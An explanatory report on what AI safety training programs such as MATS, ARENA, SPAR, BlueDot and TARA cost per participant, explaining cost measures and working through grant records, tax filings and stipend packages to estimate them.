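# The cost per participant of in-person, remote and online AI safety training

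## The training formats, who pays for them and what they publish

AI safety training programs prepare people to research how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including how governments and companies should control them. Nonprofits run most of the programs, usually outside any university degree. The shortest last a few days and take place on Zoom. The longest bring people to Berkeley or London for about three months, house and feed them, and pay them a stipend for living expenses.

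### What participants do

A residential fellowship is a full-time, in-person research program of about two to three months that covers housing and usually pays a stipend. The standard example is MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. Each fellow has a research manager and works on a research project under a mentor, often someone employed at an AI company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Fellows get a stipend, housing, meals, travel and a compute budget, which limits their spending on cloud hardware and access to AI models. The autumn 2026 cohort, the first autumn cohort in MATS's move to three fellowships a year, lasted ten weeks, and the winter 2027 cohort will last 12. Fellows can also apply to stay on for another six to 12 months with continued funding, and more than 80 percent of those who apply get the extension.

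Bootcamps teach technical skills, with research mainly as a final exercise. At ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator in London, about 30 people spend four to five weeks writing code in pairs. They work through set problems on how language models work internally, reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) and testing models for dangerous behavior, then finish with a one-week project. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend. Other bootcamps are shorter, such as OAISI's Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford, which lasted two weeks in the summer of 2025.

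In a remote project program, small teams do a part-time research project online under a mentor or research lead. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, each lasting three months and typically taking 5 to 20 hours a week. AI Safety Camp also runs for three months, but its project leads propose the projects and choose their team members. Its 2026 projects included studies of how to monitor AI models, as well as some that were not research in the usual sense, such as a YouTube channel and a campaign to recruit organizers for a protest group.

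A facilitated online course takes much less time. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, a participant spends two to three hours reading and writing, then joins about eight others for a two-hour Zoom discussion led by an AI safety expert. Anyone who wants to produce a piece of work afterwards applies for a separate project sprint.

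The part-time local cohort falls between the online course and the residential programs. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) trained 21 people in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays between March and May 2025, and 19 of them finished. They covered roughly one day of ARENA's materials per week, with a teaching assistant who joined remotely, and spent the last three weeks on projects. Participants worked together in person while living at home and keeping their jobs.

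| Format | Program | Length | Rough hours per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential fellowship | MATS | 12 weeks, full-time | 480 |
| Bootcamp | ARENA | 4–5 weeks, full-time | 160–200 |
| Part-time local cohort | TARA | 14 Saturdays plus home study | 140 |
| Remote project program | SPAR | 3 months, part-time | 65–260 |
| Facilitated online course | BlueDot | 6 days or 6 weeks | 30 |

The hours for MATS and ARENA assume a 40-hour week, which may be low for both.

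Each format combines a location, a time commitment and a pay arrangement, but some programs combine them differently. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* is full-time and pays a stipend, yet it is fully remote. MATS lets an exceptional fellow take part remotely. The label "remote" therefore describes where people work, and is only a rough guide to how long they work or whether they are paid.

The formats also serve as successive stages of training. BlueDot advertises its course as preparation for MATS, ARENA and SPAR, and ARENA reports that some of its alumni later became MATS fellows. A working researcher may have gone through three programs, so it is hard to treat the cheap ones simply as alternatives to the expensive ones.

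### Who pays

Participants usually pay nothing. Among the programs above, the closest thing to a fee is TARA's bond of 150 Australian dollars, and TARA gave 165 back to everyone who finished. Donors therefore fund the programs, and other people contribute time or space. TARA had free venues and volunteer organizers. SPAR is also a volunteer program, according to an entry titled *Mentor* on an effective altruism opportunities board, and asks its mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. Programs use these in-kind contributions without paying for them, so they don't appear as spending.

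Of the four funders that matter most here, Coefficient Giving is by far the largest. It was called Open Philanthropy until it announced its new name on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of best guesses from public information, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, for training and all other work. Some programs depend on it almost completely. For example, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave about 96 percent of the 2025 cash donations listed on MATS's *Financial Transparency* page.

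Coefficient Giving publishes a grants database for each of its funds. According to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, the databases include the vast majority of grants, which usually appear within a few months, though some entries combine similar grants. Until mid-2025, Coefficient Giving also wrote a short summary of most grants. Anyone looking for training grants has to check two databases, because Coefficient Giving now splits its former capacity-building work between a fund for AI and a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

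The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. After each round it publishes a table of each grant's recommended amount, recipient charity and purpose, which is nearly always "general support". The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommendations totaling $34.33 million. About $9.7 million of that is matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give.

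The Long-Term Future Fund specialized in small grants to individuals and new projects. EA Funds reports that it made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totaling just under $35 million, about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025 alone. The fund's managers decided in 2026 to step back and close it, as they explain in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Its public database lists the grantee, the amount and a summary of the project for each grant. Managers also used to publish their reasons for each grant, but EA Funds dropped those reports because they took too much of the managers' time. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will keep using the database and plans to publish quarterly reports.

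Manifund is a website where people post projects and donors fund them. Some of the money goes through regrantors, individuals who each get a budget to give away at their own discretion. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund publishes its grant proposals, evaluations and finances, which is more than the other three funders do. By the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s figures, its average grant in 2025 was about $26,000, compared with roughly $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving. Manifund therefore tends to fund pilots and small programs, while most of the money comes from funders that publish less.

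### What the public records can show

Grant pages are the easiest records to find but among the least informative. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research*, for instance, lists two grants totaling $3,382,029 in support of the MATS program. It doesn't give the number of fellows or a budget breakdown, so readers need other documents to calculate a cost per person. A single page also may not cover a whole cohort. Open Philanthropy made three grants to one organization and a separate grant to another for the fourth MATS cohort.

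The list of donations that MATS publishes fills some of the gaps. It gives dated amounts by donor, and records the $3,382,029 as $3,000,000 in June 2024 and $382,029 in November. It also lists compute credits donated by AI companies, separately from cash and mostly at estimated values. But the list only records income, and money received in one year may pay for cohorts in the next.

Fundraising budgets are a closer guide to cost, because organizers have to explain how they would spend the money. AI Safety Camp divides its appeal into tiers. The first covers organizers' salaries and project support for the next edition, and the second would fund the program for longer. Such a budget shows which costs organizers would cover first and, if it also states the number of places or projects, how spending would grow with size. It is still a plan, and organizers who raise only half the sum may run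 a smaller program.

The best evidence is a spending report written after the program ends, but few organizers write one. Nelson Gardner-Challis and Ruben Castaing wrote one for TARA, with the original budget, the actual total, a breakdown and the number of people who started and finished. Their report doesn't put a price on volunteers' work, and they acknowledge that future rounds will probably cost more once somebody has to pay for it.

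Tax filings are more authoritative than forum posts but less detailed. In the United States, larger charities file a Form 990 each year with their total revenue, total spending and the pay of senior staff. These figures cover the whole organization, so they are most useful when it does only one thing. Small charities can file a much shorter notice, the 990-N, which doesn't include spending. MATS posts a 990-N for 2023. Many young programs file nothing themselves because they operate under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers their money. MATS had one before 2024. AI Safety Camp's money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund goes to a sponsor called Ashgro, which also receives money for several unrelated projects.

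Finally, programs advertise packages to applicants. MATS gives an exact monthly stipend and a maximum compute budget, and it lists housing, meals and travel without amounts. A reader can use the stipend to estimate a minimum cost per fellow, because MATS is almost certain to pay it. This minimum excludes the cost of mentors, research managers and office staff.

### Four measures of cost

A cost of "$10,000 per participant" can mean several things, and programs do not always specify which. Suppose 20 people start a four-week bootcamp. The organizers have budgeted $100,000 for housing, meals and travel ($5,000 per person) and $60,000 for two teachers and a classroom.

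The average cost is total spending on a cohort divided by the number of people who started it. Here that is $160,000 divided by 20, or $8,000.

The marginal cost is the cost of adding one more participant to a cohort that is already running. A 21st person needs a bed, meals and a train ticket, but no extra teacher or classroom, so the marginal cost is $5,000. But if adding a 25th person meant hiring a third teacher for $20,000, that place would cost $25,000. TARA reports that an extra participant would have cost less than half the average, until the group became too large for its one teaching assistant.

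The $160,000 leaves out the cost of running the organization behind the bootcamp, such as reading applications, bookkeeping and renting an office all year. The full cost is all spending on a cohort, including its share of staff, offices, recruitment and overheads. If that share is $80,000, the total becomes $240,000 and the cost per participant rises to $12,000. The size of the share is partly a matter of judgment, especially when a director divides her time between several programs.

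The figures so far are budgeted. An ex post cost is calculated from actual spending after the program has ended. If travel was cheaper than expected and total spending was $220,000, the ex post cost is $11,000 per participant, which is also an average and a full cost. The divisor stays at 20 even if two people dropped out. Dividing by the 18 who finished gives a cost per completer of about $12,200, where a completer is someone who met the program's own requirements for finishing.

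So one modest bootcamp has produced valid cost figures ranging from $5,000 to $12,200. Comparing the marginal cost of one format with the full cost of another could easily show a difference that doesn't exist, or hide a large one.

### Why the comparison matters

The marginal cost is the relevant measure for a funder adding five places to an established fellowship, while a funder starting a new program has to consider the full cost, including the office. Either could also spend the money on something other than training. EA Funds argues that the field already has a lot of capacity for finding and developing people but much less for starting the organizations that would employ them, and that far more money is about to arrive. If that is right, saving a few thousand dollars per trainee matters less than it did when funds were scarce, and the number of trainees who end up in useful jobs matters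 more.

Organizers face the question earlier, when they choose a format and decide how much funding to request. A group in a city with no AI safety organizations could send its best applicants to London, or it could borrow a room and hold the training on Saturdays, as TARA did. The second option looks far cheaper, but TARA relied on volunteers and free rooms, and a group that copies its budget without them will run out of money.

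Applicants see almost none of these figures, and the formats can rank quite differently by what they cost participants. Some programs are cheap for donors partly because participants bear costs themselves, which grant records don't show. MATS covers a fellow's rent and food and pays a stipend for three months. A software engineer who takes five weeks of unpaid leave for ARENA gives up more than a month's salary, and a SPAR participant may give up 20 hours of evenings and weekends each week.

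## How to work out a cost per participant from public records

The arithmetic is one division. Multiply each payment by the share of it that served the cohort, add up the results, and divide by the number of people who started:

cost per participant = (payment 1 × share 1 + payment 2 × share 2 + …) ÷ number who started

A grant has a share of 1 if it paid for one cohort and nothing else, or 0.5 in each cohort if it paid equally for two. The hard part is mostly finding the payments and estimating the shares.

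SPAR, the remote project program, is a useful case to work through. Its paper trail is short and has several mistakes waiting in it.

### Fix the cohort and its dates

In August 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to SPAR. The grant entry doesn't name a round, and it could refer to either of two. *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* (Lauren M, 2024) gives the summer round's dates as June 14 to September 10, so that round was more than half over when August began. The next round ran from February 10 to May 17, 2025. By then SPAR had moved to Kairos, a nonprofit that Covarrubias and Topaz launched in October 2024 (*Introducing Kairos*, 2024).

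A cohort also costs money before its first day. Covarrubias and Topaz planned to open mentor applications for the February round in early November and mentee applications in December. Somebody therefore had to work on that round for at least three months before any mentee started, so a search for payments for it should cover November to May.

### Collect every payment, at its latest amount

Open Philanthropy first listed the SPAR grant at $189,350. Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main backer, now lists it at $13,300.

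For the headcount, SPAR (2025) reported more than 160 researchers in the spring round, and a Kairos job advertisement from around the same time gives over 150 participants. There doesn't seem to be a published count for summer 2024, but a rough one is possible. Kairos (2026) reports that SPAR has grown fivefold since the takeover and expects well over 500 mentees in its latest round, which implies somewhat more than 100 at the start. The SPAR grant then works out as follows:

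| Round | Mentees | Grant as first listed ($189,350) | Grant as amended ($13,300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 160 | $1,183 each | $83 each |
| Summer 2024 | about 100 | about $1,900 each | about $130 each |

The amendment changes the cost per participant by a factor of 14, far more than the choice of round does. Neither $1,183 nor $83 is a good estimate of what SPAR spent per participant. The $1,183 figure includes money that SPAR probably never received in full. The $83 figure is too low to be the whole cost of a round with paid staff, because $13,300 would cover about two months of the lowest salary in the Kairos advertisement, $80,000 a year.

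My best guess would be wrong to print as fact, but the dates suggest an explanation.

Kairos announced its takeover of SPAR about two months after the grant, so Open Philanthropy may have paid the old team for its last weeks and funded the spring round through Kairos. In that case the $13,300 was for the summer round, and dividing it by 160 uses the number of mentees from a different round.

Open Philanthropy first listed BlueDot's 2024 grant at £3,867,018, or about $4.98 million, over two years. According to Good Ventures' *BlueDot Impact* (2024), the amount changed in February 2025 and is now $2,468,511. That is almost exactly half the old amount, so using the old figure would double the grant's apparent contribution per student. The change would fit a two-year grant cut to one year, but the entry still gives the period as two years. The annual figure could therefore be about $1.2 million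 if the grant covers two years, or about $2.5 million if it covers one.

Blog posts, spreadsheets and copies of the funder's pages can show amounts from before a grant was last amended. Third-party sites such as Longterm Wiki are useful for finding grants, but they can be out of date too. Coefficient Giving's own database is the place to confirm an amount on the day of the calculation, with Good Ventures' entries as a second check.

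### Look for other recipients

Searching for a program by name can miss much of its money, because funders record each grant under the recipient's name. The recipient may be a fiscal sponsor. Sometimes one organization pays the participants' stipends while another employs the staff and rents the rooms.

A search of public records can miss much of a program's funding when grants for it went to more than one charity. Open Philanthropy gave MATS Research $3,382,029 for MATS's sixth and seventh cohorts. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* (2024) lists another $2,381,609 for the same cohorts, which went to a different charity. A reader who found only the MATS Research entry would miss 41 percent of the combined $5,763,638. Both entries are titled "MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0" and describe the program in the same words, so a reader could easily discard one as a duplicate.

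A grant for a training program may go to a company rather than a charity that runs training. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture* (2022) records a grant of $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI company, for its collaboration on a MATS program in London. Open Philanthropy filed that grant under risks from advanced AI and the later MATS grants under capacity building, so a search of only one category would miss some of the grants.

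The opposite mistake is to count the same money twice. MATS's former fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, paid it $1.5 million between late January and early June 2024. If some of that money came from earlier grants to the sponsor for MATS, adding those grants to the $1.5 million would count it twice. The safest approach is to count either all the payments funders made or all the payments the program received, but not a mix of the two.

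### Remove money for other programs and other years

Some grants to the right program don't belong in the total because they fund a different kind of support. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2024) records $709,567 for a MATS extension, which let up to 10 mentors and scholars continue their research. That is about $71,000 or more per person, for a longer period of support. Adding it to the $5.76 million would raise the apparent cost of the two main cohorts by 12 percent without adding anyone to the headcount.

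An organization's name can mislead in the same way. Open Philanthropy granted $886,285 to Kairos, which runs SPAR, but the stated purpose was advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for AI safety groups, a separate part of Kairos's work. Dividing that grant by SPAR's 160 mentees would give about $5,500 each, which is not SPAR's cost per participant. The $50 million that Kairos raised in 2026 is even harder to assign because it covers two years and many programs.

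Some grants pay for several things at once. Open Philanthropy gave the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative $1,170,000 for the operating costs of two student groups, one at Harvard and one at MIT. An even split would assign $585,000 to each, but if one group spent twice as much as the other, the amounts would be $390,000 and $780,000. Open Philanthropy also gave Arcadia Impact $1,635,580 to support effective altruism and AI groups in London, so some of it probably paid for work outside AI safety.

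Staff time is usually the best basis for dividing a grant that covers several programs, because salaries are often the main shared cost. If the organizers haven't published staff time, a budget that separates the programs is a reasonable substitute. Headcounts are a poor basis, since they give a weekend workshop participant the same weight as someone who stays for three months. If none of these records settles the division, it is better to calculate the cost per participant with both a low and a high share of the grant than to rely on a single guess.

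Grants also need to be matched to the period in which the charity spends them. A charity may receive several years' funding at once, as BlueDot did with Good Ventures' 2025 grant of $25.6 million over three years. Even a one-year grant can arrive just before the year ends. MATS received $1.24 million in the last five days of 2024, about a fifth of the cash donations it lists for that year, and can have spent very little of it before January.

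If a charity publishes its balances, there is a simple correction:

spending = income + money held at the start of the year − money held at the end

A charity that starts the year with $500,000, receives $3 million and ends with $1.7 million has spent $1.8 million. Dividing its income rather than its spending by the number of participants would overstate the cost per participant by two-thirds. In a year when the charity spends more than it receives, the same calculation would understate the cost. The spending figure covers a calendar year, so the cost of a cohort that runs from November to February includes a share of each year's spending.

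### Put unpaid help on its own line

Volunteer work and donated goods should appear next to the cash cost, and the two should stay separate.

Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator* proposal lists a minimum budget of $15,304 for a venue, operations support, computing credits, T-shirts and small program costs. The budget includes no pay for the project director, whom Singapore's AI safety institute already pays, or for the technical director, who is a volunteer. A group without volunteers or outside funding for these roles would need to add staff pay to the budget.

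SPAR's mentors can be given a rough value.

 

The spring 2025 round lasted 14 weeks, by the dates in SPAR's *Build AI Safety Skills Through Mentorship* (2025), and had over 40 mentors. At 2 to 10 hours a week each, they gave between 1,120 and 5,600 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, their time was worth $56,000 to $280,000, or $350 to $1,750 per mentee.

This estimate is loose, most obviously because mentors' hourly pay varies. Experienced researchers at AI companies earn much more than $50 an hour, while some mentors are graduate students. Lauren M also argues that a team of mentees increases a mentor's research output. To the extent that this is true, mentors get something in return for their time, and valuing that time at a full hourly wage overstates what they donate.

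Donated computing credits have a similar problem. MATS estimates that the ChatGPT Pro and Codex access it received from OpenAI in March 2026 was worth $120,000. If fellows would otherwise have spent less than that from their own budget, MATS saved less than $120,000.

### Choose whom to count

Programs more often publish the number of people they expect to admit than the number who start, because they publish the figure while recruiting. SPAR (2025) expected to accept over 200 mentees for its autumn 2025 round. Kairos later put the number at more than 300. If the round had cost $240,000, the cost per mentee would be about $1,200 using the forecast and about $800 using the later count.

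Even the later count may include people who accepted a place but never turned up, and it doesn't show how many finished. SPAR requires a midterm and a final report, so a sensible definition of a completer would be someone who worked on a project until its team submitted the final report. Cost per completer is a useful second figure when the data exist, because cost per starter can make a program look cheap even if it loses half its participants early.

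The headcount and the money also have to cover the same activity. In the same job advertisement, Kairos reports that it trained over 600 people in its first year, but that total combines SPAR with the Pathfinder Fellowship, its program for university group organizers. Dividing SPAR's spending by 600 would make its cost per participant look much lower than it was.

### Convert the currency once

The choice of exchange rate affects the dollar value of grants to ARENA, the London bootcamp. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* entries list a July 2024 grant of £245,895, or about $318,272, at $1.29 to the pound, and a January 2025 grant of £845,790, or about $1,037,061, at $1.23. Converting the second grant at the first grant's rate would overstate its dollar value by about $58,000, or 5.6 percent.

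The exchange rate at the grant date is a sensible default because it reflects what the funder gave up. For these two grants, the date is slightly uncertain because the funder updated both amounts after the award. It helps to show the original pounds next to the dollars. ARENA pays London prices, so a cost that rises in dollars but stays flat in pounds reflects the exchange rate more than any change in the bootcamp.

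### Give a range and name the measure

Suppose a bootcamp with 20 participants spent $240,000 of its own money, plus part of a $100,000 grant it shared with another program. If its share of the grant was between 30 and 70 percent, it spent $270,000 to $310,000 in total, or $13,500 to $15,500 per participant. An accurate label would be "full cost per starter, from actual spending, excluding volunteer time".

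A range should express uncertainty about a single measure. Reporting that SPAR cost "$83 to $1,183 per mentee" would be misleading, because the two figures come from different versions of one grant and neither includes everything SPAR spent. Both should be labelled "grant money per mentee from one funder". The later figure replaces the earlier one, and the full cost remains unknown until Kairos's other spending on SPAR is added.

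### A checklist for published figures

- **Cohort:** Does the figure apply to a particular cohort with known dates? A figure for "the program" may average several years in which its size and prices changed.
- **Spending:** Does it come from a budget, a grant or actual spending? Only the last is an ex post cost.
- **Recipients:** Does the total include sponsors and partner organizations? Leaving them out makes the program look too cheap.
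- **Amendments:** Do the grant amounts match the funder's database today?
- **Shared costs:** Does the total include part of the salaries of staff who work on several programs? Without it, the figure is closer to a marginal cost than a full cost.
- **Unpaid help:** Who worked for free, and could another organizer find people who would do the same?
- **Headcount:** Did the author count people who were expected, admitted, started or finished?
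- **Arithmetic:** Did the author publish both the total and the headcount? If not, nobody else can correct the figure when one of them changes.

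## Residential fellowships in Berkeley and London

Based on records up to 2025, a place at MATS cost donors between $30,000 and $60,000, and probably about $40,000. Under the winter 2027 package, a technical fellow who used the whole compute budget could cost about $76,000. Costs for the London and Cambridge programs are harder to estimate. The clearest figures come from LASR Labs in London, which pays about as much cash per week as MATS but leaves participants to find and pay for their own housing.

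### MATS's own figures

MATS has published at least five figures for the cost of one fellow, or "scholar", as it used to call them.

| Program | Cost per fellow | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort of 60, probably summer 2023 | about $35,000 | The entire program, without staff time |
| Winter 2023–24 | $22,400 | Actual cost of scholars whom extra donations paid for |
| Summer 2024 | $24,400 | One more scholar, forecast |
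| Summer 2025 | $35,000 | One more scholar, forecast |
| 2026 programs | $40,800 | One more fellow, forecast |

The first three figures come from MATS's fundraising page on Manifund. After the winter 2023–24 program, Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, reported that donations had paid for another 8.5 scholars at an actual cost of $22,400 each, or about $190,000 in all. Kidd may have divided the cost of the whole cohort by the number of scholars, or counted only what the extra scholars added. The $24,400 for summer 2024 is a marginal cost.

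The $35,000 at the top of the table excludes staff time, so it should be lower than a full cost, but it is $12,600 higher than the ex post cost of a cohort of about the same size. The more expensive cohort seems to be the earlier one, since the page lists 15 mentors for it and the winter cohort had at least 20, so inflation can't explain the difference.

Open Philanthropy had also given MATS a grant for 12 months of running costs, which didn't include the cost of another cohort. Salaries were already paid for, so MATS could reasonably ask other donors for only the added cost of each extra scholar. This explains why the request leaves out staff time. The most likely explanation for the remaining $12,600 gap is the stipends.

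### Stipends on another charity's books

In winter 2023–24, MATS gave its scholars housing and an office and reimbursed their travel and computing costs. A separate charity, AI Safety Support, rather than MATS, offered stipends as grants to those who completed the program. The rate was $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, according to MATS's retrospective on that cohort.

Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $732,631 for its part in the cohort. That is about $11,600 for each of the 63 scholars, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work at $30 an hour, so the grant appears to have covered little besides stipends.

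Adding $11,600 to the ex post cost of $22,400 gives $34,000, which is close to the unexplained $35,000. So the two lower figures probably exclude stipends and the $35,000 includes them. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but it would also explain why Kidd asked donors for $35,000 per additional scholar for summer 2025, which was $10,600 (roughly one stipend) more than a year earlier.

If the guess is right, MATS's costs rose much less than its quotes did. In late 2025 Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow in the 2026 programs at $40,800, which is 82 percent more than $22,400 but only 20 percent more than $34,000. MATS also lengthened the program from about ten weeks to 12, so the weekly cost per fellow would have stayed at about $3,400.

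The $30 rate was a cut from $40 an hour in summer 2023. In a MATS survey, alumni said they would have come for $2,160 a month on average, counting the 35 percent who would have come for nothing. The others needed $3,486 on average. MATS chose $4,800 because it would have been enough for 85 percent of them, and estimates that the saving made room for about 18 more scholars.

As MATS acknowledges, a survey of alumni can't include people who stayed away because the pay was too low. Alumni also already know how useful the program turned out to be. Still, their answers suggest that stipends could fall some way before many fellows dropped out. MATS has since raised its stipend to $6,400 a month for winter 2027, a third more than the 2023–24 rate.

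Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, copied MATS's stipend of $4,800 a month for its winter programs that year, which included the Astra Fellowship.

### The 2024 accounts

MATS became independent of its fiscal sponsor in 2024, so its Form 990 for that year is the first to show substantial spending. Siviq, a website that republishes charities' tax filings, reproduces the form line by line.

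The list of 2024 cash donations on MATS's website seems to be complete. The donations add up to $6,248,394, and MATS reported revenue of $6,308,393 to the tax authorities. The difference is within a dollar of the $60,000 that others still owed MATS at the end of December.

MATS spent less than half of that income:

| 2024 spending | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, benefits and payroll taxes | $1,284,514 | 44% |
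| "Program specific expenses" | $1,001,411 | 34% |
| Accountants, lawyers and other outside services | $282,381 | 10% |
| Travel | $129,988 | 4% |
| Rent and other occupancy costs | $116,474 | 4% |
| Everything else | $111,674 | 4% |
| **Total** | **$2,926,442** | **100%** |

Occupancy costs of $116,474 are far too low for an organization that houses dozens of people in Berkeley, so most of the housing, food and venue costs are presumably among the program-specific expenses. MATS reported no grants to individuals, so stipends are missing here too and have to be added separately.

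The number of scholars per cohort is harder to establish. The winter 2023–24 cohort had 63. For summer 2024, Kidd expected to accept 3 to 5 percent of 1,220 applicants, or at most 61 people, but by late 2025 MATS was taking 100 per cohort. A range of 60 to 100 seems safe.

How much of the $2.93 million went to the winter cohort is also uncertain. MATS Research began the year with no assets and had received only $1,000 by the end of January, so its old sponsor must have paid at least some of the winter bills directly. Two extreme assumptions put limits on the cost:

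- If MATS Research paid for both cohorts in full, it spent $18,000 to $24,000 per fellow. With a stipend of $12,000, for ten weeks at $30 an hour, the cost was $30,000 to $36,000.
- If it paid for the summer cohort alone, it spent $29,000 to $49,000 per fellow, or $41,000 to $61,000 with the stipend.

The second range is probably too high. MATS put $1,024,181 of its spending under "general programs and events held for alumni", nearly as much as the $1,191,653 it recorded for the MATS program itself. That seems too much for alumni events alone, so much of it probably paid for the extension phase.

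Staff costs are the largest item, at $8,000 to $21,000 per fellow on the same headcounts. Adding them to the early figure of $35,000, which excludes staff time, gives $43,000 to $56,000. This sum combines figures from different years, and MATS was growing fast. It had eight full-time staff when it wrote its Manifund page and reported 27 employees for 2024.

Some of those employees are research managers, who help fellows plan their projects and get past obstacles. In the winter 2023–24 survey, the median scholar valued this help at $1,000 and the median mentor at $3,000. With nearly three scholars per mentor, the combined value is about $2,000 per scholar, well below the cost of staff. But staff also choose applicants, find housing and run events, so the survey covers only part of their work.

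A cash figure can leave out mentors' time. In the same survey, 95 percent of mentors reported that time spent on another scholar would have come out of their own projects, so an additional fellow also displaces some senior research.

### The grants for 2024 and 2025

A second estimate comes from the grants for the next two cohorts, in summer 2024 and winter 2024–25. Open Philanthropy gave MATS and AI Safety Support $5.76 million for the two cohorts, and Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* lists another $660,000 for the winter cohort's research costs.

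The total is $6.42 million, or $32,000 to $54,000 per fellow if each cohort had 60 to 100 fellows. This range is based on income, and it is reassuring that it overlaps heavily with the range from the accounts, which is based on spending. The income-based range may be a little low because MATS had other donors in 2024, including Founders Pledge, which gave $584,000.

The same method does not work for 2025. MATS lists $20.9 million in cash donations for that year. Dividing by 200 fellows gives about $104,000 each, two and a half times the cost Kidd was quoting for an additional place.

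Timing explains a good part of this. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy made MATS a two-year grant of about $23.6 million, and the $11,823,980 that MATS received in July is almost exactly half of it. The summer cohort had already started by then, so much of the money must have been for 2026.

A better estimate divides the full $23.6 million by the number of fellows it could cover. MATS's alumni total rose from 446 in its summer 2026 announcement to 527 in the autumn one and 631 in the winter 2027 one, which suggests recent cohorts of about 80 to 105. Four cohorts of that size would have about 370 fellows, at $64,000 each. If the grant also paid for an autumn cohort and MATS expanded to 120 fellows at a time, as Kidd hoped, it would cover about 580 fellows at $41,000 each.

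The lower figure matches Kidd's quote partly by coincidence, because it depends on an expansion that hadn't happened yet. Kidd was still raising money for that expansion after the grant, so Open Philanthropy may not have meant to pay for all 580. The higher figure treats the whole grant as the cost of the main fellowship, but some of the money probably pays for extensions.

### The packages for 2026 and 2027

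MATS's advertisements give more current figures. MATS offered summer 2026 fellows a fixed stipend and compute budget. For autumn, it switched to monthly amounts of $5,000 for the stipend and $8,000 for compute. For winter 2027, it raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the compute budget on technical tracks to as much as $16,000. The table converts the monthly amounts to totals, counting 12 weeks as 2.77 months.

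| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Maximum compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $11,500 | $18,500 | $30,000 |
| Winter 2027, non-technical | 12 weeks | $17,700 | $22,200 | $39,900 |
| Winter 2027, technical | 12 weeks | $17,700 | $44,300 | $62,000 |

All four packages also include housing, meals and travel, so the totals leave out a large part of the cost.

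The summer package fits Kidd's figure of $40,800 well. Subtracting the stipend and the full compute budget leaves $13,800, or $1,150 a week, which is a plausible cost for a room, meals, flights and a little extra staff time in Berkeley.

The winter 2027 MATS package no longer fits within $40,800 per fellow. The compute ceiling for a technical fellow is $44,300, which exceeds that amount even before housing. A technical fellow who used 52 percent of the ceiling would reach $40,800 in stipend and compute alone. A non-technical fellow who used the full budget would come within $1,000 of that total.

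The ceiling is only a maximum, though, and past cohorts seem to have used much less. The $660,000 grant for research costs in winter 2024–25 comes to $6,600 to $11,000 per fellow, depending on cohort size. If that grant covered most of the cohort's computing, the new technical ceiling is four to seven times what fellows recently needed. Needs may have risen since then, and MATS presumably had a reason to double the budget.

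Keeping $13,800 for housing and other costs gives a rough estimate for one more technical fellow in winter 2027:

| Share of compute budget used | Marginal cost |
|---|---|
| None | $32,000 |
| A quarter | $43,000 |
| Half | $54,000 |
| All | $76,000 |

A quarter to a half seems the most plausible range, which would make the new fellowship somewhat more expensive than the 2026 quote. Almost all of the uncertainty is about compute. If 100 technical fellows each used the full budget, compute alone would cost $4.4 million, 1.5 times the total spending in MATS's own accounts for 2024.

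Donated credits could reduce the bill, but the ones MATS lists are small by comparison. OpenAI's $120,000 of access would come to $1,200 each for 100 fellows.

### Extensions

Most fellows stay on after the main program, and the extension can cost more than the program itself. MATS expected about 75 percent of its summer 2026 fellows to stay on. Those who continue after the autumn 2026 program get $7,680 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month.

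| Extension | Stipend | Maximum compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $46,080 | $48,000 | $94,080 |
| 12 months | $92,160 | $96,000 | $188,160 |

The older grant in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* was at least $71,000 per person, which would cover at least nine months of today's stipend if none of it went to other costs.

A funder who supports MATS as a whole pays for both the main program and the extensions. If three-quarters of fellows continue for six months and use no compute, extensions add about $35,000 for every fellow who starts. The total is then about $75,000 per fellow, including $40,800 for the main program. With 12-month extensions and full use of compute, it would be about $182,000.

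The $104,000 per fellow in 2025 donations is less surprising given these numbers. Some of that money was for later years, but some probably reflects that MATS now offers most fellows something closer to a year of funded research than a three-month course. Comparisons with a bootcamp or an online course should use the cost of the main program alone, since neither of those comes with a year's pay afterwards.

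### LASR Labs

At London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, teams of three or four people write a paper in 13 weeks under one supervisor. For summer 2026, LASR Labs offered a stipend of £11,000 plus food, office space and travel. It has raised the stipend by 36 percent, to £15,000, for the cohort that starts in January 2027.

Neither announcement lists housing, and LASR Labs says its stipend is for living expenses in London. LASR Labs is therefore a borderline residential fellowship, but it is full-time and in person, and it competes with MATS for applicants.

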